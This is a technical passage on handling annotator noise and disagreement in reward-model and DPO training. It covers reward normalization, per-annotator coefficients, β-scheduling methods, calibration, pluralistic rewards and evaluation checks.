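Developers often normalize rewards before they train the policy. Subtracting a mean doesn't change the optimal policy, because a constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt cancels. Dividing all rewards by one global standard deviation s is equivalent to multiplying λ by s. In the example, s is 0.73 if the developer first centers each prompt's rewards, so a λ of 0.5 works like a λ of 0.36. The log-odds for the clean prompt are still four times those for the noisy one.

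Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, instead normalizes rewards within each prompt. It samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. The division cancels τ(x), but it also cancels real differences between prompts in how much better one response is than another. The table adds a third prompt, on which the better response is only slightly better. The standard deviations come from the reference policy's responses, and λ is again 0.5.

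| Prompt | Utility gap | Learned gap | No normalization | Within-prompt normalization | If the reward were utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large difference, τ = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Large difference, τ = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Small difference, τ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 0.622 |

With two equally likely responses, the standard deviation of the rewards is half the gap between them, so dividing by it makes every gap 2. GRPO recomputes the standard deviation from each new group, so its exact probabilities differ, but the scale of a prompt's rewards still cancels. The last two prompts have the same learned gap, so no normalization based only on the rewards could treat them differently.

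Within-prompt division also amplifies errors in the reward model. If two responses are equally good but estimation error gives them scores 0.02 apart, their normalized gap is still 2. The method is easiest to justify when quality varies by about the same amount on every prompt, which is unlikely in a dataset that includes both birthday messages and medical advice.

### Low reward variance slows training

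Noise also affects how quickly a policy approaches its optimum. Policy-gradient methods sample responses and raise the probability of those that score above average. When the likely responses all score about the same, each update is small. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the reward across the initial policy's responses. This bound holds no matter how accurately the reward model ranks responses.

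Doubling the temperature on every prompt halves the rewards, which cuts their variance V to a quarter and raises the lower bound on training time by a factor of about 1.6. Normalizing rewards globally removes this effect, but not the difference between prompts. In the two-prompt example, the reward gradient on the noisy prompt is initially a quarter of that on the clean one. Developers usually run policy-gradient training for only a few epochs, so the policy may not even reach the heavily penalized optimum on noisy prompts.

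Razin and colleagues tested the role of variance on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and labeled the training pairs with it. They trained five reward models with different shares of pairs sampled from the policy itself, and built a sixth by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

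| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, no pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True order, smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% |

The reward that ranked responses in the true order but with smaller differences between them improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of epochs, a learned reward worked better than the true one. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one deliberately built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation is partly a result of the design.

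Accuracy mattered more later in training. With a learned reward, the true reward leveled off sooner and could fall, and more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL. Comparing reward models after a fixed number of steps can therefore favor a different one than comparing them at a fixed KL. Pooling annotators of unequal precision compresses large gaps between rewards while largely preserving their order, so it may slow training in a way that accuracy does not measure.

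### A separate DPO coefficient for each annotator

DPO has no separate reward to rescale, so a correction for unequal noise has to go into β. If annotator k has precision γ_k, substituting the policy's log-ratios for utility, as in the derivation of β = λ/τ, gives

P(k prefers a to b) = σ(λγ_k Δ),

where Δ is how much further training has raised a than b on a logarithmic scale. Annotator k's labels therefore need the coefficient β_k = λγ_k. With λ = 0.1 and precisions of 2 and 0.5, the coefficients are 0.2 and 0.05. The arbitrary common scale of the precisions does not matter if the developer tunes λ.

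For a utility gap of 1, the correct target is Δ = 1/λ = 10, and both annotators' labels lead to it when each annotator has a separate coefficient. With a single β of 0.1, the precise annotator's labels alone would give Δ = 20, and the noisier annotator's alone would give Δ = 5. As in reward-model training, weighting the loss changes where the fitted Δ falls between 5 and 20 but does not correct either target.

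He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, prove that weights cannot reproduce varying coefficients. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to Δ has magnitude βσ(−βΔ), so replacing a coefficient of 0.2 with a weight on a loss whose coefficient is 0.1 would require

weight = 0.2σ(−0.2Δ)/(0.1σ(−0.1Δ)).

This is 2 at Δ = 0, where training starts, about 0.89 at Δ = 10, and about 0.10 at Δ = 30. A fixed weight can match only one point on this curve.

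Differences in noise between prompts also affect DPO. With a single β, the target for a pair is its utility gap divided by βτ(x), so the policy again moves further on prompts with less noisy labels.

### β also changes the size of the updates

The gradient is multiplied by β, so its magnitude is β/2 at the start of training, when Δ = 0. Lowering β to weaken the penalty therefore also shrinks the updates.

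Kruzhilov measured the combined effect by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3 with plain stochastic gradient descent, a fixed learning rate and five random seeds. Initial gradients were proportional to β to within about 2% across a twentyfold range. The KL divergence from the reference policy rose from 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at β = 0.0005, the lowest value in the main comparison, the policy barely moved. The theory of the optimal policy predicts instead that KL always rises as β falls.

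A simple model explains the peak. Suppose training effectively stops once the gradient on a pair falls below some tolerance t. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to t gives

Δ = (1/β) log(β/t − 1), for β above 2t.

When β is below 2t, the policy stays at its starting point. Above that, Δ rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6t and then falls. Kruzhilov estimated t at about 0.0006 from the position of the observed peak, so the curve resembles the data partly because t was fitted to them.

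Most developers use Adam or AdamW, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradient. This division cancels a common factor of β unless β is extremely small, and Kruzhilov finds that the cancellation works for the usual values between 0.01 and 0.2. The division does not cancel differences between annotators within a batch, because the optimizer rescales only their combined gradient.

The DPO loss is also a poor guide for choosing β. It depends on β and Δ only through their product, so runs with different policies can have the same loss. Two of Kruzhilov's runs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-labeled comparisons, had nearly identical validation losses. But their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

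Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β, which leaves the optimum unchanged and removes the extra factor of β from the gradient. With annotator-specific coefficients, the developer should divide every label's loss by the same number, such as the average β_k. Dividing each label's loss by its own β_k would give imprecise annotators too much influence. If annotators with precisions of 2 and 0.5 judged close pairs equally often, this would take about 36% more labels to reach the same accuracy as dividing by a shared number.

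### Three methods that vary β by pair

Several methods adjust the coefficient without estimating anyone's precision. They disagree about which pairs should have the larger one.

| Method | Larger DPO coefficient for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Batches that the policy already separates widely | To avoid overfitting to easy pairs |
| Adaptive preference scaling | Ambiguous pairs | To leave room for larger reward gaps on clear pairs |
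| SP²DPO | Pairs with a large and certain difference | To learn more from informative pairs |

Under the noise model, the coefficient for a pair is λ/τ and depends only on how noisy the label is. A larger utility gap makes the label more predictable without changing the coefficient. Two pairs judged at the same temperature need the same β, even if their gaps are 0.5 and 3.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, based their method on an experiment with two versions of a dialogue dataset. The original pairs were close in quality. In the other version, the rejected response came from a small language model, which made the difference obvious. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33% on the close pairs, but tended to improve it on the obvious ones. Their method therefore sets

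β = β₀[1 + α(M − M₀)],

where M is the batch's average implicit reward gap, β₀Δ, M₀ is a running average of M, and α controls the strength of the adjustment. The method also drops a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs with unusual gaps.

For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 51.5% with ordinary DPO to 57.1% with both filtering and a varying β. Varying β alone gave 55.2%, and filtering alone gave 53.4%. With 410 million parameters, filtering accounted for more of the gain.

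Wu and colleagues also tried a separate β for each pair. In a mixture with 40% obvious pairs, this lowered the win rate from 29.2% to 16.8%, while the batch-level version raised it to 34.9%. They attribute the drop to outliers, whose extreme gaps produce extreme values of β. A batch average is more stable, but it cannot reflect the reliability of individual annotators, because each batch mixes their labels. The method is therefore better understood as a regularizer than as a correction for unequal noise.

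Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, learn a scaling factor c_i for each pair and minimize

−c_i log σ((r_w − r_l)/c_i) + ρc_i,

where ρ is a constant that controls how the factors are distributed. They write c_i as τ, but it is not a noise temperature, since clear preferences get the larger values. In the DPO version, Δ takes the place of the reward gap, so the effective coefficient is 1/c_i and is smaller for clear pairs.

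This stretches large gaps, which pooling tends to compress, but it does so regardless of who gave the labels. The stretch can also be abrupt, because in the ideal solution for a single pair, c_i jumps from its lower to its upper bound when agreement passes a threshold set by ρ. With bounds of 0.1 and 5 and a threshold of 80%, a pair with 75% agreement would get a reward gap of 0.11 and one with 90% agreement would get a gap of 11, even though their log-odds differ only by a factor of two. Hong and colleagues also offer a version with a quadratic penalty, which makes the change gradual.

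In three simulated robot tasks, the method raised the best policy's return by 6%, 9% and 28%, although the reward models' accuracy hardly changed. The preference labels came from the true reward, so these tests show that a more flexible reward scale can help a policy, not that the method corrects for unreliable annotators. On summarization and dialogue, the method also had higher win rates than ordinary DPO, as judged by a language model.

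He and colleagues set the coefficients before training. Three language models, each with three different prompts, rate how large the difference between two responses is and how certain they are that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. The coefficient is

β_i = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × certainty,

with the product averaged across prompts and models. Certainty belongs in this formula, because a doubtful label calls for a smaller β. Size does not, according to the noise model.

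A larger coefficient β also produces larger updates early in training but a smaller final Δ for the same level of agreement. The optimal Δ is 9.8 for a pair with 95% annotator agreement and β = 0.3, but 13.5 for a pair with 60% agreement and β = 0.03. With enough training, the policy could therefore move further on the pair with less agreement, the reverse of what He and colleagues intend.

They tested the method on four models trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

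| Model | Random β per pair | Best single β | Default ensemble | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.02% | 7.45% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.35% | 41.08% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
| Mistral-7B | Not reported | 32.57% | Not reported | 31.23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.02% | 34.80% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

The default ensemble beat random coefficients on all three models where both were tried, which suggests that the ratings contain useful information. But it did not beat a well-chosen single β on any of them. The best configuration beat the single β on two of four models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points. However, He and colleagues had picked that configuration from at least nine candidates by its score on the same test, whereas the single β came from only three. These results only weakly support replacing a tuned β with a per-pair schedule.

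### Calibrating rewards to each annotator

*PEBS* corrects the reward after training instead of changing the loss. It uses PRISM's ratings from 0 to 100 and models annotator j's rating of a response as

rating = a_j r + b_j + error.

The slope a_j describes how many rating points the annotator gives for each unit of reward, and the offset b_j describes how generously they rate in general. The method first fits a separate line to each annotator's ratings. It then shrinks each slope and offset toward the population average, giving the annotator's own estimate the weight

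variance between annotators / (variance between annotators + sampling variance of the estimate).

Given the variances in the paper, an annotator with 6 ratings keeps about 56% of their own offset, and one with 50 ratings keeps about 91%.

The test covered 1,394 annotators and a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Errors are root mean square errors on held-out ratings.

| Calibration | Error in rating points | Compared with one line for everyone |
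|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| Separate lines, no shrinkage | 23.73 | 7.0% lower |
| Separate lines, with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

The improvement falls to 7.55% when the method predicts later ratings from earlier ones, and to 5.88% when it predicts a conversation from the annotator's other conversations. Predictions improved for 72% of annotators and got worse for 28%. The paper recommends using the population line until an annotator has given five ratings.

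Most of the gain comes from the offsets. Shrinking only the offsets reduces the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for shrinking only the slopes. The gain from offsets appears even with a shuffled reward that contains no information about the responses. Offsets cancel whenever an annotator compares two responses, so the 8.58% figure is weak evidence of how much calibration would improve a policy.

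An annotator's slope also doesn't measure their precision. An annotator who uses the whole scale has a steep slope but may be no more consistent than one who stays between 40 and 60. Measuring precision requires comparing each annotator's slope with the size of their errors.

*PEBS* proves that calibration cannot change pair accuracy or best-of-n choices if every slope is positive, because a line with a positive slope preserves the order of scores. One of the 1,394 annotators had a slightly negative slope, but the measured accuracy was 68.34% both with individual calibration and with one line for everyone.

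The paper also reports that relabeling pairs with the calibrated reward and training a new DPO policy raised pair accuracy by 8.8 points on one model and 12.9 on another. By the same proof, if calibration applies the same annotator's line to both responses in a pair, the uncalibrated reward would pick the same winners. The gain could therefore come from relabeling rather than calibration.

### The test of calibration in policy training

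The most direct evidence about policies comes from *PEBS*, which used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 policy on PRISM prompts with a public Skywork reward model. *PEBS* reports that the uncorrected reward collapsed at KL divergences of 1.0 or more, while the calibrated reward did not. The difference in a judge's reward was 2.16, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

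The paper reports this result in one sentence, without identifying the judge, defining collapse or giving the scale on which 2.16 is measured. It also omits the number of seeds, the KL coefficients and whether the KL is per token or per response. A KL of 1 nat would be a modest departure from the reference policy if measured over a whole response, but a very large one if measured per token.

The paper also does not explain how the calibration entered the training. If PPO used one average line for all prompts, the optimal policy would be

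π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(a·r(x,y)/λ),

where a is the average slope. This is the policy that the uncorrected reward gives with a KL coefficient of λ/a. At the same KL, both rewards would have the same optimum, so any difference would have to come from the optimization.

If each prompt instead used the line of the annotator who wrote it, the effective coefficient would be λ/a_j, which varies between prompts. Calibration could then change the optimum even at a fixed KL. The offsets would still cancel at the optimum, but they could affect PPO during training by changing how much rewards vary between prompts within a batch.

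A more informative experiment would sweep λ for both rewards, compare the policies at equal KL over several seeds, and use a judge unrelated to either reward. It would also include a control with the fitted slopes shuffled among annotators. If the shuffled slopes prevented the collapse just as well, the benefit would come from changing the scale of the rewards, not from matching that scale to each annotator.

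## Telling noise from disagreement and checking the correction

The main objection to the reliability models described so far is that they all assume one shared utility. They measure reliability by how closely an annotator's labels follow that utility, so an annotator who consistently wants something else gets the same score as one who guesses.

### The consistent dissenter

Suppose most annotators in a pool prefer the warmer of two responses, while one prefers the better-sourced one. Warmth and sourcing vary independently, so she agrees with the majority on half the pairs. When she judges the same pairs again some weeks later, she makes the same choice 95% of the time. If all the pairs are equally clear to her, she picks the response she prefers 97.4% of the time, since 0.974² + 0.026² ≈ 0.95.

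Reliability models do not account for this consistency. If the shared utility gap is 1, her 50% agreement gives a fitted precision of log(0.5/0.5) = 0. With the shrinkage described earlier, the estimate would be only 0.24 after 200 labels. Crowd-BT would estimate her honesty parameter at 0.5, and the Dawid-Skene model would give her votes no weight.

If warmth and sourcing conflicted on most pairs, she would agree with the majority less than half the time, and Crowd-BT would use her labels in reverse. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* also allows negative precisions and interprets zero or negative values as non-expert or even adversarial behavior.

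Fitting a separate precision for each annotator can hurt a minority more than pooling does. Suppose 80 annotators judge close pairs by warmth alone and 20 by sourcing alone, all with the same sensitivity. With unlimited data, a pooled fit gives sourcing a quarter of the weight of warmth. A fit with separate precisions gives sourcing no weight and sets the precision of the 20 dissenters to zero. The smaller group's criterion would also get no weight if the split were 51 to 49, because the model fits best when it follows the larger group exactly and treats the smaller group's choices as random.

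### Self-consistency and agreement

Comparing how often annotators repeat their own choices with how often they agree with the consensus separates dissenters from guessers.

| | Usually agrees with the consensus | Often disagrees with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Usually repeats own choices | Use the labels, and check for shared mistakes with gold questions | Keep the labels at full weight and find out the reason |
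| Often changes own choices | Check the measurement, because this combination is rare | Clarify the task and allow ties, then down-weight what remains noisy |

The lower-left combination is rare because agreeing with a fixed consensus requires some consistency. An annotator who agrees with the consensus on 90% of a set of pairs must repeat at least 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of their choices when shown the whole set again, if the repeats are independent. A much lower repeat rate suggests that the repeated pairs were harder than the others.

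An annotator who consistently dissents may have different values, may have misread the instructions, or may notice errors that others miss, like the coding expert who spots a fatal bug. Ghafouri and colleagues add that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating the same comparisons does not reveal the difference. The developer has to ask annotators to explain some of their choices. If they understood the task differently, the remedy is better instructions and new labels, not a separate reward.

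Annotators can score inconsistently for different reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in PRISM where someone scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on different occasions. In 25 cases, such as a routine greeting, they saw no basis for a preference. In 14, the person could reasonably weigh different considerations each time. For example, one annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting the first kind, but think the second contains a weak signal that better questions could strengthen.

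None of this diagnosis is possible with anonymous forced choices, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove. An even split could come from people who guess, from two firm camps, or from people who have no preference but must choose. Offering a "no preference" option identifies the last group. Repeats identify the camps through the formula

P(two annotators disagree) − P(one annotator changes their choice) = V/2.

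V is the variance between annotators in their average choice, with the two responses counted as 1 and −1. The paper's symbol for V is τ, but it is not a noise temperature. On an evenly split pair, two random annotators disagree 50% of the time. If each annotator changes their own choice 5% of the time when asked again, V is 0.9. If all annotators guess, they also change their own choices 50% of the time, and V is zero.

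Unequal precision also makes V positive. With precisions of 2 and 0.5 and a utility gap of 1, two random annotators disagree 37.3% of the time, and one annotator changes their choice 34.0% of the time when asked again. If every annotator picks the better response at least half the time, the difference between these rates is at most m(1 − m)/2, where m is the majority's share of the votes minus the minority's. This limit is 12.5 percentage points for a 75–25 split and zero for an even one. Unequal precision alone cannot explain a larger difference.

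Saravanan and colleagues propose asking for more information when many annotators have no preference, personalizing when V is high, and otherwise treating disagreement as noise. Their rule worked in simulations with 512 ordinary labels per comparison, plus at most 64 repeats and 64 labels with the extra option. Their formal guarantee would require about 9,000 repeats in the same setting to classify one comparison with 95% confidence. Real datasets often have only a few labels per pair, so a developer would have to apply the rule to groups of similar comparisons.

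### How much disagreement is more than noise

*Diverging Preferences* looked for annotators who preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. This happened on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, including pairs that the published HelpSteer2 data had left out because of high disagreement. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. The most common were:

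| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The paper concludes that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influence over 75% of it. But the researchers inferred the causes from the text and did not ask annotators to repeat their choices. If two responses differ in length, annotators may disagree because they want different lengths, or because they find the responses equally good and guess. The stronger evidence is that annotators preferred opposite responses by a significant margin on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

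People can also disagree about which response is best while accepting more than one. For example, 1957 and 1963 are both defensible dates for Malaysia's independence, the first for Malaya and the second for the larger federation. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one response that most had accepted.

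The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded responses reflected coherent points of view.

### The economists' debate about scale and taste

Economists who model consumer choice have argued over the same problem. They distinguish *taste*, the relative weights a person gives to features such as price and speed, from *scale*, which multiplies all of a person's weights and corresponds to precision. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) found that a model with differences in scale scored better than the standard model with normally distributed tastes on all ten datasets they tested, by two criteria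 that penalize extra parameters.

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, replied that such results don't show that people differ in scale. Researchers can estimate only the product of scale and taste from choices, so a flexible enough distribution of tastes already includes any differences in scale. They tested this on 17,020 choices between travel routes by 2,197 people in Denmark.

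| Distribution of the weights on time and cost | Log-likelihood without a separate scale | With a separate scale |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −9,654 | −9,347 |
| Lognormal | −9,327 | −9,324 |

Adding a separate scale to normally distributed weights improved the fit by 307. With lognormal weights, the improvement nearly disappeared, because the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal. Most of the first improvement therefore came from a better-shaped distribution and does not show that some people chose more randomly than others.

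Reliability models let scale vary but not taste, so they are more restrictive than either side's models. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, warn that the scale parameter then absorbs at least some of the variation in taste. In the Danish data, letting only scale vary improved the fit by 1,121 over giving everyone the same weights, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of unequal reliability. Letting tastes vary as well improved it by another 931. The scale-only model also lowered the estimated value of an hour's travel time from 38 to 9 kroner, so how a model treats noise can change the estimated trade-offs.

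When an annotator has given many labels, some disagreement can be distinguished from noise. If one annotator gives accuracy twice the weight of style and another does the reverse, no difference in temperature can explain their labels. But an annotator who cares half as much about everything still looks the same as one with twice the temperature. Hess and Rose recommend using measured characteristics or additional measurements to explain differences in scale, but caution that these may also pick up other differences.

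### Learning more than one utility

Shirali and colleagues give each type of user a separate reward and ask how to combine them into a single policy. They prove that only a weighted sum, such as the average, ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the preferences. Other rules depend on arbitrary constants in the rewards. For example, adding 5 to all of one type's rewards doesn't change its choices, but can change which type is worst off, and so which policy is best for the worst-off type.

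The usual methods do not maximize the average. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types who rate short, medium and long summaries:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average but wins 50.3% of its comparisons, while each of the others wins 49.8%, so DPO ranks it first. More data would not reverse this ranking, even though the margin is tiny.

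Anonymous labels do not determine the average reward. If labels from the same person can be linked, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much rewards vary between types and partly correct DPO. If every type judges every pair, the unanimous verdicts are enough to recover the average. The odds that a type prefers a to b are e^Δ, where Δ is that type's reward gap. Multiplying these odds across types gives e^(ΣΔ), the odds that all types choose a rather than all choosing b. With two types and gaps of 3 and −1, the log-odds among unanimous verdicts are 2, twice the average gap of 1. The log-odds in the pooled labels are only 0.45.

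This method discards every pair on which the types disagree, which is 71% of all pairs in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss applied directly to the policy can use those pairs and still converge on the right answer. In a test with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, the method raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But the researchers redrew the labels on each pair until all three types agreed, so the test did not measure the effect of discarding pairs.

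They suggest the more practical approach of fitting one reward per type, averaging the rewards, and relabeling the data with the average. This brings back the problem of scale, since a type twice as noisy as another gets half the weight.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) do not sort users into types. They train a weighted set of rewards so that the share favoring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They fit each new reward model to the errors of the previous ones, and prove that the number of rewards needed grows only in inverse proportion to the permitted average squared error. On four datasets, two to four rewards matched the votes better than any single reward could if used only to pick the preferred response. This is a weak baseline, because a single Bradley-Terry reward can also predict a 70–30 split.

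The method assumes that each annotator has a fixed preference, so it treats noise as real disagreement, which is the opposite of a reliability model's mistake. Suppose everyone prefers the same response, but 10% of labels are random. The worse response then gets 5% of the votes, and a perfectly calibrated set of rewards gives 5% of its weight to rewards that favor it. A policy trained on one of those rewards would learn to produce the worse response. Repeated comparisons would help the developer estimate how much of the split is noise before matching the set to it.

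### The case for a single reward

A deployed model often has to answer without knowing who is asking. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy may also be preferable where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. If an answer omits a dangerous drug interaction, annotators who like it anyway should not get a separate reward as a group. Halpern and colleagues also accept that people may share one standard for safety, and warn that extreme personalization can reinforce biases and create echo chambers.

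Separate rewards also need much more data. Twenty labels from an annotator are too few to estimate even one precision well, let alone a full set of tastes. An intermediate option is to keep a shared reward and give each annotator small adjustments on a few features, such as length, with a penalty that pulls the adjustments toward zero. A taste for sourcing, rather than noise, can then account for the dissenter's choices.

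A single reward model can also flag pairs that annotators disagree on. *Diverging Preferences* trained one that predicts both a mean and a variance for each response. On MultiPref, it was about as accurate as a Bradley-Terry model (66.4% and 66.3%). At identifying pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, it scored 0.615, compared with 0.458 for Bradley-Terry and 0.5 for chance.

### Comparing the remedies

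One remedy, the noise-robust loss, does not require annotator identities. It assumes that annotators flipped a share ε of all labels. Write g for the reward gap in favor of the labeled winner and ℓ(g) for the usual loss, −log σ(g). There are two common forms:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε)ℓ(g) + εℓ(−g),
corrected loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(g) − εℓ(−g)]/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose annotators prefer the better response 90% of the time but flip 10% of their labels, so it wins 82% of the time.

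| Loss, with ε = 0.1 | Fitted probability | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 82% | 1.52 |
| Smoothed | 76% | 1.13 |
| Corrected | 90% | 2.20 |

Label smoothing limits overconfidence but further shrinks the reward gap between the two responses. The corrected loss recovers the true gap if the assumed flip rate, ε, is right. If 82% of votes favor one response and the developer wrongly assumes a 20% flip rate, the fitted probability would have to be 103%, so the gap grows without limit. When annotators are assigned at random, the correction requires only their average flip rate, even if some flip more than others. But if the 18% of votes for the other response were honest dissent, the correction would exaggerate the consensus.

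| Remedy | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping annotators | Identifiers, with gold questions or repeats | Removing dissenters along with guessers |
| Collecting more labels | Random assignment and a larger budget | Greater confidence in a shared mistake |
| Majority vote | Several labels per pair | Hiding minorities and exaggerating close calls |
| Noise-robust loss | A good estimate of the overall flip rate | Counting dissent as error, or using the wrong rate |
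| Flip model | Identifiers, overlap and some gold questions | Reversing dissenters' labels |
| Temperature model | Identifiers and overlap on the same utility gaps | Ignoring dissenters and trusting judges that share a bias |
| Separate rewards | Identifiers and many labels per person or type | Learning noise as taste |
| Calibrated set of rewards | Several labels per pair | Giving careless votes a reward of their own |

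When the data has no annotator identifiers, the safest choice is to assign comparisons at random and collect more labels, because neither requires the developer to decide whose votes are errors. If the data has identifiers and repeated comparisons, the developer should look for annotators who consistently dissent before fitting flip rates or temperatures.

### Acceptance checks

A developer can start by plotting a calibration curve for each annotator, with the predicted probability of a choice on one axis and how often the annotator makes it on the other. With a pooled model, precise annotators choose the better response more often than predicted and noisy ones less often, so wrong temperatures are visible in the curves. Flips are visible too, because they make the curve level off below 100% on easy pairs. The dissenter's curve looks normal, since a precision of zero predicts 50% agreement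 and she does agree 50% of the time. Plotting her choices against a feature such as the difference in sourcing would reveal the pattern.

Likelihood on held-out labels can reveal an annotator whose choices are consistent but whom the model treats as noise. If the model gives her zero precision, its loss on her labels is 0.69 per label, the same as for coin tosses. If she repeats 95% of her choices, a model of her own taste could reach about 0.12 or less. A large gap between an annotator's actual loss and the loss their consistency makes possible means that the model is missing a stable pattern in their choices. The held-out prompts should be new to the model, so that memorization can't help, and the developer should assign them to annotators at random. Otherwise, a reward distorted by how prompts were routed to annotators will score as well as a correct one.

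Adding noise on purpose tests whether the method can measure reliability. If the developer flips a random 20% of the labels from an annotator with η = 0.95, the new estimate should be about 0.77, and the learned reward should barely change. To test temperature estimates, the developer can replace an annotator's labels with ones simulated at half their fitted precision. Failure suggests a programming error, too few labels per annotator or a network that has memorized its data. Shuffling the annotator identifiers provides a control, since any remaining differences in estimated reliability are due to chance. The developer should also add an artificial dissenter, such as one who always prefers the shorter response, and check whether the method mistakes them for someone who guesses.

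The developer should next check how much influence each demographic group has on the reward. Influence on close pairs grows with the square of precision, so a group that provides 20% of the labels with half the precision of everyone else has only about 6% of the influence on those pairs. The developer should then compare how often members of each group repeat their own choices. If a group with low fitted precision is as consistent as the others, the model has probably mistaken its tastes for noise. PluriHarms (Ghafouri et al.) found that demographic and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, which is a reason to doubt large differences in fitted precision between groups.

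Finally, the developer should train policies on the pooled and corrected rewards with several KL coefficients, and compare them at equal KL. Otherwise, a policy can seem better only because the correction changed the reward's scale. Pair accuracy can't detect this change, because rescaling preserves the order of responses. People from different groups should judge the results, because a language model can pick a winner even when people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, a model judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators, about as often as on pairs with high agreement (73.1%).

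Evaluations should also report win rates by group. Suppose a correction raises a policy's win rate from 55% to 58% among the 80% of people who hold the majority view, and lowers it from 50% to 40% among the rest. The overall win rate rises from 54% to 54.4%, even though the policy has become much worse for the minority.
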